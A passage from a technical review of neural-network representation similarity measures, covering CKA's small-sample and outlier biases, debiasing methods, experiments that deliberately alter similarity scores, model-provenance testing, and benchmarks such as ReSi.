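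| Linear CKA | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Procrustes cosine | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Regression R² | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Mean CCA | 0.02 | 0.98 |

CKA and CCA rank the two cases in opposite order. Even with a variance of 7.1 instead of 30, a shared direction brings CKA to 0.5, although it holds only 12 per cent of the total variance.

Which score is more useful depends on what the strong direction represents. In the networks Nguyen and colleagues studied, it was background colour, which matters little for recognising animals and vehicles. In other layers it may separate the classes. A direction's variance is not enough to determine whether the task depends on it. Davari and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ding and colleagues in which CKA hardly changed after the removal of weak components that a classifier needed.

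### Too few inputs

CKA is above 0 even for two layers that have nothing to do with each other. Let X and Y each have n inputs and p units, and let all the activations be independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Centering the columns leaves n − 1 independent values in each, so the expected parts of the CKA formula are:

1. The numerator ‖YᵀX‖² has p² entries. Each is a sum of n − 1 products with mean 0 and variance 1, so its expected square is n − 1. The total is p²(n − 1).
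2. In the denominator, XᵀX has p(p − 1) entries off the diagonal, each with an expected square of n − 1. Each of the p diagonal entries is a sum of n − 1 squares, and its expected square is (n − 1)(n + 1). The total is p(n − 1)(n + p), and YᵀY has the same total.
3. Dividing gives an expected CKA of about p/(n + p).

| Units p | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
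| 512 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.29 |

CCA has the same problem. On average, a fraction p/(n − 1) of the squared length of a random pattern over the inputs lies in the space that p other units span, so the expected mean squared correlation is p/(n − 1). It reaches 1 when p = n − 1, which is consistent with the theorem of Kornblith and colleagues about wide layers.

The table overstates the problem for most trained layers, because their variance is concentrated in a few directions. With unequal variances, the participation ratio γ replaces p, and the chance level is about γ/(n + γ). A layer of 4,096 units with a participation ratio of 25 has a chance level of only 0.02 on 1,000 inputs. However, adding noise to a layer raises both γ and the chance level. Consistent with this, *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding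 noise to representations averaged over tokens raised ordinary CKA, as did shuffling, although neither adds real correspondence.

The excess comes from the diagonals of the Gram matrices, the self-comparisons that ordinary RSA leaves out. These entries are squared lengths, so they are positive. For random data, the diagonal products sum to about np², which is essentially the whole numerator because the off-diagonal products average to 0.

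The *debiased* version of CKA removes the diagonals. It uses an estimator of HSIC due to Song and colleagues. If K̃ and L̃ are the two Gram matrices with their diagonals set to 0, and **1** is a column of ones, the estimator is

HSIC_u = [tr(K̃L̃) + (**1**ᵀK̃**1**)(**1**ᵀL̃**1**)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2·**1**ᵀK̃L̃**1**/(n − 2)]/(n(n − 3))

The second and third terms replace the usual centering, which would bring the bias back. Debiased CKA uses this estimator in both the numerator and the denominator of CKA.

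For networks A and B, the bracket is −112 + 266.7 − 400 = −245.3. For A with itself, and for B with itself, it is 912 + 266.7 − 400 = 778.7. The debiased score is −0.32, while ordinary CKA is 0.22. The debiased score exactly equals the score from RSA with squared distances and Pearson correlation here because every input has the same average distance to the others. Four inputs are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the example shows that debiasing can change the sign.

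Debiased CKA is still slightly biased because it is a ratio of estimates, but unrelated layers score about 0 whatever their width. It can also be computed in batches. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the HSIC estimates over batches of 256 images, and this average converges to the same value for any batch size. Averaging the ordinary estimates would keep the bias of each small batch.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, showed how much this can matter with real data. They compared image classifiers with brain recordings from people who saw the same images. One set of recordings used fMRI, which measures blood flow, and covered 720 images with up to about 1,000 measurement points per brain region. Ordinary CKA rose steadily across the classifiers' layers, but it rose in much the same way when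 they shuffled the images in the brain data. It was also high when they replaced the recordings with random numbers.

Debiased CKA was about 0 for shuffled and random data. For fMRI data in the correct order, it was slightly positive. Early visual regions matched lower layers best and later regions matched upper layers, as in previous work. Debiased CKA showed no similarity for magnetic recordings of the same kind of task, where ordinary CKA had given the same scores for shuffled and unshuffled data. Murphy and colleagues think a cleaner signal might reveal some similarity.

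Debiasing does not help when researchers have recorded only some of the units, which is normal in neuroscience. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, found that the debiased score is then too low by a factor of about

1/√((1 + (γ_a − 1)/Q_a)(1 + (γ_b − 1)/Q_b))

where Q_a and Q_b are the numbers of recorded units and γ_a and γ_b are the participation ratios of the full populations. If two populations with the same geometry have a participation ratio of 300 and a researcher records 200 units from each, the expected score is 0.40 instead of 1. The cause resembles that of the other bias. The denominator compares each recorded unit with itself, which makes it too large. Chun and colleagues correct this by leaving out those terms too. Researchers who can record every unit of an artificial layer do not need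 this correction.

### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Two networks can score highly because they received the same inputs. Two nearly identical photographs will probably produce similar activations in the early layers of almost any network, trained or not. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* by adding large random noise to every weight of two networks. The first layers of these networks had a CKA of 0.99 on 20 images. A pretrained network and a fine-tuned copy of it scored 0.95, though they should have much more in common.

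Their correction subtracts the part of each Gram matrix that the similarity of the raw inputs can predict. If K₀ is the Gram matrix of the inputs, they replace K by

K − αK₀, with α = Σ_ij K_ij K₀_ij/Σ_ij K₀_ij²

This is a linear regression of K on K₀. They then remove any negative eigenvalues, because CKA requires a matrix of dot products, which cannot have negative eigenvalues. For RSA, the subtraction is enough, and it is applied to distances. After the correction, the scrambled networks scored 0.43 and the pretrained and fine-tuned networks scored 0.72. With only 20 images, small-sample bias probably contributed to the original score of 0.99, so the example does not isolate the effect of the inputs.

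A larger test compared a network trained on ImageNet with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and counted how many of the 50 pairs scored clearly higher than pairs of random networks. Averaged over the network's blocks, the share rose from 24 to 50 per cent for CKA and from 2 to 25 per cent for RSA. No version of either measure showed a difference in the deeper blocks.

The correction also helped when the inputs differed between comparisons. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual language model on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian, and compared each fine-tuned model with the original on text in that language. They expected similarity to be lower for languages further from English, which had the most data in the original training. Ordinary CKA had a rank correlation of −0.23 with their measure of closeness between languages, and the corrected version had 0.72. But the correction hardly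 improved predictions of which networks would be similarly accurate on distorted images, where the correlation rose from 0.139 to 0.145.

Subtracting input similarity can also remove structure that the networks share for good reason. If the Gram matrix of the raw inputs in the running example is ffᵀ, the correction removes f from networks A and B, leaving only g in each, and their CKA rises from 0.22 to 1. For A and C it falls from 0.11 to 0, even though they share f. Cui and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for comparisons across datasets and expect it to change little on a single dataset. They also note that in some neuroscience applications the input similarity is part of what researchers want to measure.

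High scores in early layers deserve particular caution. Davari and colleagues found high CKA between the early layers of a network trained on CIFAR-10, one trained on random labels and an untrained one, even though the layers' filters looked very different and linear probes showed that the layers were not equally useful. The high scores that Usama and Chang found between untrained language models may partly have the same cause.

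### How much data the networks were trained on

The number of training examples also affects similarity, but it changes the representations rather than the estimate. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio trained pairs of identical networks on separate, noisy datasets from the same source. They consider CKA unsuitable for strongly curved representations, so they used a measure based on how well an input's nearest neighbour in one layer predicts which inputs are close to it in the other. This measure is 0 for unrelated layers.

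For linear networks with one hidden layer, they derived the correlation between the two learned representations. If s is the signal-to-noise ratio of the training data and a is the number of training examples per input dimension, then for a above 1 it is

s/(s + 1/(a − 1))

With s = 5, the correlation is 0.83 at a = 2, 0.33 at a = 1.1 and 0 at a = 1. It is also low just below a = 1. The derivation assumes that the two training sets have the same principal components, but simulations without that assumption agreed with its results.

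The dip occurs near the *interpolation threshold*, where a network has just enough capacity to fit all its training data. Umar and Laio found a similar dip in nonlinear networks, including image classifiers trained on separate parts of CIFAR-10. Randomizing some of the training labels made the classifiers less alike.

Similarity did not reliably track performance. When the linear networks had more training examples than input dimensions, those trained on cleaner data were more alike but had the same test error. This weakens Morcos and colleagues' suggestion that similarity between networks could predict their accuracy, at least when the networks differ in the amount or quality of their training data.

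### Checks that follow

These problems leave traces that a researcher can look for before interpreting a score:

- Plot the length of each input's activation vector in both layers, and recompute the score without the top 1 per cent and the top 10 per cent. A large change means that a few inputs determine the result.
- Report the participation ratio, and recompute CKA without the largest principal component of each layer. In the example with one strong direction, this takes CKA from 0.95 to 0 when only the strong direction is shared, and from 0.05 to 1 when only the weak ones are.
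- Report a measure that weights directions differently alongside CKA. Davari and colleagues recommend Procrustes distance, partly because it is easy to interpret.
- Use debiased CKA, state the number of inputs and units, and repeat the calculation on half the inputs. A score that comes from small-sample bias rises when the sample shrinks. For random layers of 512 units, ordinary CKA goes from 0.34 with 1,000 inputs to 0.51 with 500.
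- Compare the score with scores for shuffled inputs. If the inputs come in groups, such as frames from the same video, the shuffling has to respect the groups, because the guarantees that Gröger and colleagues prove for their correction assume that the inputs are interchangeable.
- Score untrained networks of the same design on the same inputs, and score each layer against the raw inputs. If those scores are nearly as high, training may have contributed little to the similarity.
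- Train a second pair of networks that differ only in their random start, with the same amount of data. Their score shows how much two networks differ by chance, and a difference smaller than that needs no other explanation.

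## Changing the score on purpose

Outliers and dominant directions can distort a similarity score by accident. Researchers have also changed scores deliberately, by training a network or adjusting a dataset until the score reached a chosen value. If a score can change a great deal while a network's behaviour stays the same, a change in the score does not necessarily mean that the behaviour has changed.

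### Rewriting a CKA map

Davari and colleagues tried this on trained image classifiers. They started with a network of eight convolutional layers and an output layer, which classified 85.9 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They then trained it further to produce a CKA map of their choice, by minimising

L = L_distill + λ Σ_ij ln cosh(M_ij − T_ij)

Here M_ij is the CKA between layers i and j, and T_ij is the target value. The ln cosh of a small difference is roughly half its square. L_distill penalises any departure from the original network's outputs. The weight λ balances the two goals. Davari and colleagues lowered it whenever accuracy on held-out images had dropped by more than a set tolerance, and raised it otherwise. They used the unbiased estimator of HSIC, so small-sample bias does not explain the results.

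The table lists test accuracy, in per cent, for three targets. For the Gaussian kernel, the bandwidth is a multiple of the median distance.

| Network and measure | Original | First and last layers alike | All layers alike | All layers unlike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, linear CKA | 85.9 | 85.4 | 85.5 | 85.4 |
| Convolutional, Gaussian CKA, 0.8 | 85.9 | 85.5 | 85.4 | 84.3 |
| Convolutional, Gaussian CKA, 0.4 | 85.9 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 81.7 |
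| Convolutional, Gaussian CKA, 0.2 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.4 | 85.3 |
| Vision transformer | 88.7 | 88.3 | 88.5 | 85.2 |

Raising the scores never reduced accuracy by more than 0.6 points. Lowering linear CKA in the convolutional network had a similarly small effect, but accuracy fell by 4.2 points with a Gaussian kernel at 0.4 times the median distance and by 3.5 points in the vision transformer. Scores therefore seem easier to raise than to lower without losing much accuracy.

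Davari and colleagues also used arbitrary targets, training the network until its CKA map resembled a drawing of a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, or a sword. Accuracy stayed between 85.3 and 85.7 per cent.

A more practical test used ResNet-34, a standard residual network, at two, four and five times its normal width. The wide networks' maps differed visibly from the normal network's. After training towards the normal network's map, the wide networks produced nearly the same map. Accuracy went from 93.9 to 93.3 per cent at twice the normal width, from 93.7 to 94.1 at four times and from 93.7 to 93.2 at five times. The maps still resembled the normal network's on scans of lymph node tissue, which look nothing like the training photographs. A wide network can therefore perform about as well without the distinctive pattern in its map, as Nguyen and colleagues also found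 when they removed the blocks.

The evidence that behaviour stayed the same is good but coarse. On corrupted versions of the test images, the convolutional network's average accuracy was 66.0 per cent before the changes and between 65.5 and 66.0 per cent after them. But two networks with similar accuracy, such as 85.9 and 85.4 per cent, could in principle give different answers on as many as 28.7 per cent of images. The distillation term discourages such disagreement, though Davari and colleagues report accuracy, not the rate of agreement.

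### How the activations changed

The objective specifies the map but not how the activations should change to produce it. To see how they had changed, Davari and colleagues took the network whose layers had all become alike and plotted the test images along the first two principal components of its last hidden layer. Part of a single class had moved far from the other images in one direction. Their theorem on shifted inputs describes this kind of change. Shifting images in only one of two layers lowers the CKA between those layers, while shifting the same images in both raises it.

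The running example shows both effects. Networks A and C share only f, and their CKA is 0.11. Adding a third unit to each network raises their CKA to 0.93. The unit's activation is 12 for input 4 and 0 for the other inputs, and its outgoing weight is zero, so neither network's output changes. If only one of two copies of A receives the extra unit, the CKA between the copies falls from 1 to 0.60.

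Moving the activations of a small group of inputs can give two otherwise unrelated large layers a high CKA. For example, if each layer has a participation ratio of 10 on a set of 10,000 images, it is enough to move the same 200 images in both layers. Shifting their activations by about seven times the typical length of an activation vector, in a direction in which that layer's activations don't otherwise vary, gives a CKA of about 0.9. In the CIFAR-10 test set, 200 images would be a fifth of one class.

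CKA correctly detects that the activations changed. The experiments show that networks with very different CKA maps can have the same accuracy. They do not show that the networks still work as they did before, because 30 more passes through the training data could have changed the computation as well as the map.

### Whether ordinary training prevents it

Davari and colleagues say that they do not mean to cast doubt on linear CKA or on earlier work that used it, because some of the transformations they studied may not arise in many applications. This seems reasonable, since ordinary training contains no term that rewards a particular CKA map, and a map is unlikely to form a picture, such as a goblin, by chance.

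Theory gives the reply some support, at least for linear networks with one hidden layer. Braun and colleagues showed that a task leaves the hidden representations almost free, but they also proved that the training data completely determine the Gram matrix for the solutions with the smallest weights. Training that keeps weights small should therefore leave much less room for arbitrary representations.

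Their results also show that low error on new data and robustness to input noise do not fix the Gram matrix the way minimising all the weights does, so a network can perform well and still have its similarity score changed. Minimising the hidden activations together with the output weights also fixes the Gram matrix, but usually at a different value. Two well-trained networks could therefore differ in CKA because their training penalised different quantities.

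The displacement does occur unintentionally. The blocks that Nguyen and colleagues found came from a few images with very large activations, in networks trained in the usual way. The reply is strongest for networks of moderate size that one team trained under the same conditions, and weaker for very wide or deep ones. Davari and colleagues urge caution when the training procedure is unknown or uncontrolled, as with publicly released pretrained models.

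### High scores without the task's information

A different approach leaves out the network and optimises the data. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, wanted to know what counts as a good score when researchers compare a model with brain recordings. They used recordings from five experiments on monkeys and proceeded as follows:

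1. Fill a matrix of the same size as the recordings with random numbers.
2. Compute its similarity to the recordings, and adjust every number in the direction that raises the score.
3. Repeat until the score is close to 1.
4. Along the way, train a linear classifier on the synthetic data to read out a variable that mattered in the experiment, such as which feature of a display the monkey had to attend to.

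They then recorded the score at which the classifier's accuracy had risen 90 per cent of the way from chance to its accuracy on the real recordings. For one dataset from the prefrontal cortex, this score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. It also varied between datasets. With the angular Procrustes score, about 0.5 was enough for the prefrontal data, but a dataset from the frontal eye field needed more than 0.8. On the frontal eye field data, CKA and unregularised linear regression came close to 1 while the synthetic data still lacked much of the information. Some versions of regression with a penalty and held-out conditions did too.

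Part of the spread between measures is only a matter of scale. The angular Procrustes score is 1 − 2θ/π, where θ is the Procrustes angle, so a score of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of 0.71 and a score of 0.8 to a cosine of 0.95. The rest comes from the weight that each measure gives to small components. If noise of the same variance replaces component k of a dataset, and λ_k is that component's variance, then approximately

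CKA = 1 − λ_k²/Σλ_i², Procrustes cosine = 1 − λ_k/Σλ_i

Replacing network A's weak feature, which has 10 per cent of the variance, leaves CKA at 0.99, the Procrustes cosine at 0.90 and the angular score at 0.71. Accordingly, the synthetic data acquired the largest principal components first during optimisation, and the small ones much earlier under Procrustes than under CKA. Random data with the same variances as the recordings gave nearly the same order, so we can learn little about the brain from the order.

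Cloos and colleagues also optimised pairs of measures together to see which combinations of scores are possible. On the frontal eye field data, a high Procrustes score guaranteed high scores on both CKA and unregularised regression. The reverse did not hold, since the Procrustes score could take a wide range of values when the regression score was 0.9. A CKA close enough to 1 does guarantee a high Procrustes score, but the guarantee is weak when a few directions dominate.

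Procrustes distance is therefore the hardest of these measures to get a good score on without reproducing the smaller components. If a benchmark ranks models by their similarity to brain recordings, any change that raises the score improves a model's rank, and CKA or unregularised regression would be easier to exploit than Procrustes distance. No network produced the synthetic data, so the experiment shows what is possible but not what trained models usually do. Cloos and colleagues add that their results depend on the optimisation method as well as the measures.

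### Similarity as a training target

Raising a similarity score during training can also change what a network learns. In *Training the Untrainable* (2024), Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues trained each network on its usual task with an added loss of 1 − CKA between its layers and those of a fixed "guide" network, summed over pairs of layers. One test used deep fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from all units of the previous layer. These normally overfit ImageNet immediately, improving on the training images while getting worse on new ones, but they did not do so when the guide was a residual network.

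The guide helped even when it was untrained, so Subramaniam and colleagues conclude that CKA transfers some of the advantages of the guide's design. The improvement also lasted after they disconnected the guide early, which suggests that the added loss had moved the network to a better starting point. The guided fully connected networks were still too inaccurate to be useful as classifiers, but other pairings produced larger gains. For example, guided deep convolutional networks without residual connections closed much of the gap to residual networks.

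These results are compatible with those of Davari and colleagues, who changed the map of a network that had already learned its task, using a second loss to keep its outputs from changing. Subramaniam and colleagues instead applied the similarity loss while the network was still learning. Their results with untrained guides also show that a high score need not mean shared ability, because a network became better at classifying images by resembling one that could not classify them.

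### Similarity as evidence of a model's origin

Developers of language models sometimes want to know whether someone has built a new model from their weights without permission. The person who trained the new model may have a reason to hide its origin. In *REEF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed using CKA to test for this. They ran 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions, through two models and compared the activations at layer 18. Models derived from Llama-2-7b had an average CKA of 0.997 with it, while unrelated models averaged 0.222. The score stayed above 0.99 even after fine-tuning on 700 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

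Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) later replicated the test in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* and got very different results. They applied it to 56 models from seven families, with a threshold of 0.5. The test correctly flagged all 98 related pairs, but also flagged all 672 unrelated pairs. The average score was 0.889 for related pairs and 0.728 for unrelated pairs.

With only 200 inputs, small-sample bias raises the scores but doesn't fully explain them. Debiased scores for seven pretrained models with no common ancestor still ranged from 0.61 to 0.80, while scores for copies of the same models with random weights averaged 0.46. Tang and colleagues infer that training on similar data makes unrelated models alike. But Usama and Chang, using different models and inputs, found that untrained models were more alike than trained ones.

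The choice of models may also explain why Zhang and colleagues reported much lower scores, since they compared every model with Llama-2-7b. Tang and colleagues counted successive generations of models from one developer as unrelated, although these may share training data. One such pair, Qwen3-1.7b and Qwen2.5-7b, scored 0.685, slightly higher than the 0.674 for Qwen3-1.7b and its instruction-tuned version.

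CKA works better for ranking candidate source models than for testing them against a fixed threshold. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reran the REEF procedure on 34 models. The true source ranked first in 15 of 22 cases and in the top three in 21. A derived pair outscored an unrelated pair about 95 to 97 per cent of the time, depending on the version of the comparison. The score contains information about origin, but a value of 0.7 means little without other models' scores for comparison. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) also uses other models for comparison. It measures how similar two models' outputs are and reports a link only if the suspected pair is significantly more similar than every independently developed control model.

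Zhang and colleagues tested whether a copier could lower the score on purpose and concluded that it was not feasible. They fine-tuned OPT-1.3B, a small language model, with a loss that penalised CKA to the original. When they combined this loss with the normal task loss, CKA did not fall. When they used it alone, CKA fell but the model only repeated words such as "and". This seems to contradict the results on image classifiers, but the attack targeted the model's *logits*, the scores it assigns to each possible next token. Logits determine a model's output, so moving them away from the original's will naturally damage that output. REEF measures a hidden layer, where Davari and colleagues found much more freedom to change CKA without harming the model.

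Tang and colleagues attacked their own measure, an alternative to CKA that records how far each layer moves the representation of each input. An attacker who knew the method but not the owner's test inputs drove the similarity towards −1 on substitute inputs. On the owner's private inputs, the similarity stayed above the 0.5 threshold, and stronger attacks mostly damaged the model. Secret inputs protected this measure, but they might not protect CKA, because Davari and colleagues' altered maps carried over from photographs to tissue scans. None of the three studies tried to lower a language model's hidden-layer CKA while holding its outputs fixed, which is the attack REEF would have to withstand.

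## Tests in which the right answer is known

A score that someone can change on purpose may still be accurate in ordinary use. Researchers test this with comparisons where they know the right answer before they compute any score. They establish that answer in one of two ways.

*Grounding by design* means building networks that should be similar within a group and different between groups. For example, a researcher can train some networks on correct labels and others on shuffled labels, as Morcos and colleagues did, then check whether pairs from the same group score higher than mixed pairs. The test uses only the order of the scores, so it works for measures on any scale. It does not work if the networks did not learn what the design intended.

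*Grounding by function* tests a measure against differences in what the networks do. If one pair of networks differs more in outputs or accuracy than another pair, its representations should usually differ more too. The researcher does not need to know what caused the difference in outputs or accuracy. However, that difference may come from the final classifier instead of the layer being compared, and Braun and colleagues showed that networks with identical outputs can have very different representations. Even a good measure will therefore not follow the outputs perfectly.

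### Matching layers

In the best-known test whose right answer is fixed by design, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten networks with the same architecture from different random initializations. For each layer of one network, they found the layer of another network with the highest similarity score, and counted the match as correct if the two layers had the same position. They tested small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and the encoders of translation transformers, where they could record activations at four points within each layer. The table lists the percentage of correct matches.

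| Measure | Convolutional | Transformer, after normalisation | After rescaling | After attention or feed-forward step | After adding the input back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 85.4 | 86.9 | 90.8 | 84.7 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
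| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| Gaussian CKA, bandwidth 0.4 | 99.1 | 92.3 | 96.5 | 89.1 | 98.1 |

The first column shows the result that made CKA popular. The convolutional networks have nine layers besides the output, so guessing would be right about 11 per cent of the time, and the CCA family did little better. The mean canonical correlation was right only 1.4 per cent of the time, and doing worse than guessing suggests a systematic error. Layer width may explain this error. If each channel at each position counts as a unit, the first layers have about 16,000 units, and two unrelated layers of that width would have a mean squared correlation of about 0.33 on 50,000 images. Many layers could then match best with the widest layers, whatever they represent.

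The transformer layers all have the same width, and their representations covered 75,804 tokens. On these networks, CCA matched layers better than linear CKA at three of the four points, so CKA's large lead in the first column does not carry over to every kind of network.

A more basic weakness is that a measure can pass the test while ignoring most of the representation. Suppose every layer had its own typical participation ratio, the effective number of dimensions it uses. Comparing these ratios would match the layers perfectly without checking whether the two networks represent any given input similarly. A measure also scores better on the test if it ignores differences between networks trained from different random initializations, which is desirable only if those differences don't matter.

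### Sensitivity and specificity

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) borrowed two requirements from medical and statistical tests. A measure should have *sensitivity*, meaning that it responds to changes that affect what a representation can do, and *specificity*, meaning that it does not respond to other changes.

They first tested specificity on BERT, a transformer that reads text, by comparing five pairs of copies trained from different random starts. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one copy was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer in its own network. CKA did better, rating the two seventh layers as more alike than layers 7 and 4, or 7 and 10, of the same network. Procrustes distance was in between, distinguishing layers only when they were four or five apart.

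To test sensitivity, they deleted a layer's principal components one after another, starting with the smallest, and compared the reduced layer with the original. The effect on each score follows from the formulas. If λ_i is the variance of component i, and the sums marked "kept" run over the remaining components, then

linear CKA = √(Σ_kept λ_i²/Σ λ_i²), Procrustes cosine = √(Σ_kept λ_i/Σ λ_i)

If each deleted direction counts as a correlation of 0, mean CCA is simply the share of components that remain. For example, deleting g from network A in the running example leaves CKA at 0.99 and the Procrustes cosine at 0.95, while mean CCA falls to 0.5. The differences are larger in a wide layer. Suppose a layer has 768 units, as in the BERT model, and that the variance of its i-th component is proportional to 1/i:

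| Components deleted | Linear CKA | Procrustes cosine | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 per cent | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| 85 per cent | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| 97 per cent | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.03 |

Ding and colleagues counted a change in a score as noticeable when it exceeded the typical difference between two networks trained from different random starts. They also trained a linear probe on the remaining components to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. In BERT's last layer, the probe's accuracy was 80 per cent with all the components, and guessing would give 50 per cent. PWCCA crossed its threshold after about 55 per cent of the components had been removed, when the probe's accuracy was 75 per cent. Procrustes distance crossed its threshold after about 85 per cent had been removed, with accuracy at 70 per cent, and CKA after 97 per cent, with accuracy at 63 per cent.

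This is strong evidence that CKA can miss a loss of usable information. It is less clear how often this happens, because ordinary training does not delete a layer's small components and leave the rest untouched. The experiment also did not test whether BERT itself relies on the small components.

Ding and colleagues then replaced the thresholds with a more general procedure. They collected many representations, took the one with the highest accuracy as a reference, and measured how much each of the others differed from it in accuracy and in representation. A measure's score is the rank correlation between the two differences. The table gives five of their six language tests.

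| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and random start | Sentiment, by probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Deleted components and random start | Sentiment, by probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Random start of fine-tuning | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Random starts of pretraining and fine-tuning | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
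| Random starts of pretraining and fine-tuning | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Average of all six tests | | 0.580 | 0.557 | 0.544 |

Procrustes distance has the highest average, and people often cite this paper as a reason to prefer that measure. But Procrustes leads CKA by only 0.02 and came first in just one of the six language tests. Its advantage is that it was never far behind the best measure. On image classifiers, CKA and Procrustes were practically equal, with averages of 0.307 and 0.303.

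The third row complicates the first experiment. It uses 100 copies of BERT that differ only in the random start of their fine-tuning. They were about equally accurate on ordinary sentence pairs, but on misleading pairs their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent. All three measures detected some of this difference, although the researchers computed them only on ordinary pairs. A measure that responds to the random start may therefore be detecting a real difference between the networks, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge. This weakens the case that PWCCA's response to random starts is simply a fault.

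None of the measures did well on the last two language tests, or on predicting the accuracy of 100 image classifiers on corrupted pictures, where the correlations were 0.06 or less. The networks' accuracies may have differed too little for any measure to detect the differences, or the differences may arise in parts of the representation that ordinary inputs do not reveal.

### The *ReSi* benchmark

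Ding and colleagues studied three main measures on two kinds of network. *ReSi*, by Klabunde, Wald, Schumacher and colleagues, is much broader. It applies 24 measures to 14 architectures and seven datasets. Four of the architectures process graphs, such as networks of papers that cite one another, three process language and seven process images. Each of the six tests has its own ground truth:

| Test | Networks compared | What a good measure should do |
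|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | Ten that differ only in random start | Give lower scores to pairs that differ more in accuracy |
| Output difference | The same ten | Give lower scores to pairs that disagree more on single inputs |
| Label randomisation | Groups of five, trained with different shares of random labels | Score pairs within a group higher than pairs between groups |
| Shortcuts | Groups of five, trained on inputs with an added hint that gives away the label more or less reliably | The same |
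| Augmentation | Groups of five, trained on data altered to different degrees | The same |
| Layer order | Layers of a single network | Give lower scores to layers that are further apart |

The first two tests use grounding by function and the other four use grounding by design. All the scores compare the last hidden layer, except in the layer test. The results are rank correlations for the two function tests and the layer test, and the *area under the precision–recall curve* for the three group tests. This area measures how consistently pairs of networks from the same group come first when all pairs are sorted by their score. A value of 1 means every same-group pair ranks above every mixed pair. With two groups of five networks, 20 of the 45 pairs are from the same group, so a random order would give about 0.44.

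The next table shows a small part of the results. The first number in each cell is for BERT on film reviews, and the second is for ResNet-18, a residual network, on photographs.

| Measure | Accuracy difference | Output difference | Label randomisation | Shortcuts | Augmentation | Layer order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | −0.06 / 0.36 | 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.38 / 1.00 | 0.61 / 0.90 | 0.96 / 0.87 |
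| RSA | −0.23 / 0.06 | 0.44 / 0.12 | 0.48 / 0.75 | 0.47 / 1.00 | 0.61 / 0.98 | 0.96 / 0.97 |
| Procrustes, normalised | −0.14 / 0.21 | 0.40 / 0.24 | 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.43 / 1.00 | 0.52 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.55 |
| Procrustes, not normalised | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.49 / 0.10 | 0.86 / 0.70 | 0.52 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 0.58 | 0.89 / 0.55 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.17 / −0.11 | 0.54 / 0.36 | 0.35 / 1.00 | 0.64 / 1.00 | 0.39 / 0.79 | 0.96 / 0.55 |
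| PWCCA | −0.33 / −0.02 | −0.32 / 0.13 | 0.27 / 0.81 | 0.32 / 0.99 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 1.00 / 0.11 |

No measure did best on every test, even for a single network and dataset. PWCCA ordered BERT's layers perfectly but almost failed to order those of ResNet-18. Nearly every measure in the table separated the image classifiers that relied on different shortcuts, so that test is little help in choosing between them. None of the measures separated the BERT models well. The correlations with accuracy difference were all weak, which makes it even less likely that, as Morcos and colleagues suggested, similarity between networks of one design can predict their accuracy.

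Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Measures of shared neighbours did best on graphs. Jaccard similarity, which researchers had rarely used for this purpose, did best on vision, although it does not stand out in the ResNet-18 results above. Normalised Procrustes distance consistently ranked in the better half, which agrees with the findings of Ding and colleagues. RSA and SVCCA did not stand out.

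The two Procrustes rows differ only in whether the calculation first divides each matrix by its norm. On BERT's randomised labels, Procrustes scored 0.49 with normalisation and 0.86 without it, so BERT models that memorise random labels probably differ from the rest partly in how large their activations are. On a graph network, however, normalising raised the correlation with output difference from −0.18 to 0.63.

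By contrast, reporting the Procrustes angle instead of the normalised distance did not change these results, because all six tests use only the order of the scores and the two versions always put pairs in the same order. The tests therefore cannot show whether a score of 0.8 is high, or whether a gap of 0.1 between two scores is large.

Klabunde and colleagues checked that the networks in each group behaved as intended, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully control what a network learns. Two networks could behave identically but work differently inside, so a correct measure would look wrong. They also used fixed settings for each measure, and other settings might change the ranking.

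Newer measures now compete on this benchmark. Khandaita and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, reported the best results so far on several of its language and vision tests, and on accuracy with unfamiliar data in the style of Ding and colleagues. They turn a centred Gram matrix into a table of probabilities for moving from one input to another in a random walk:

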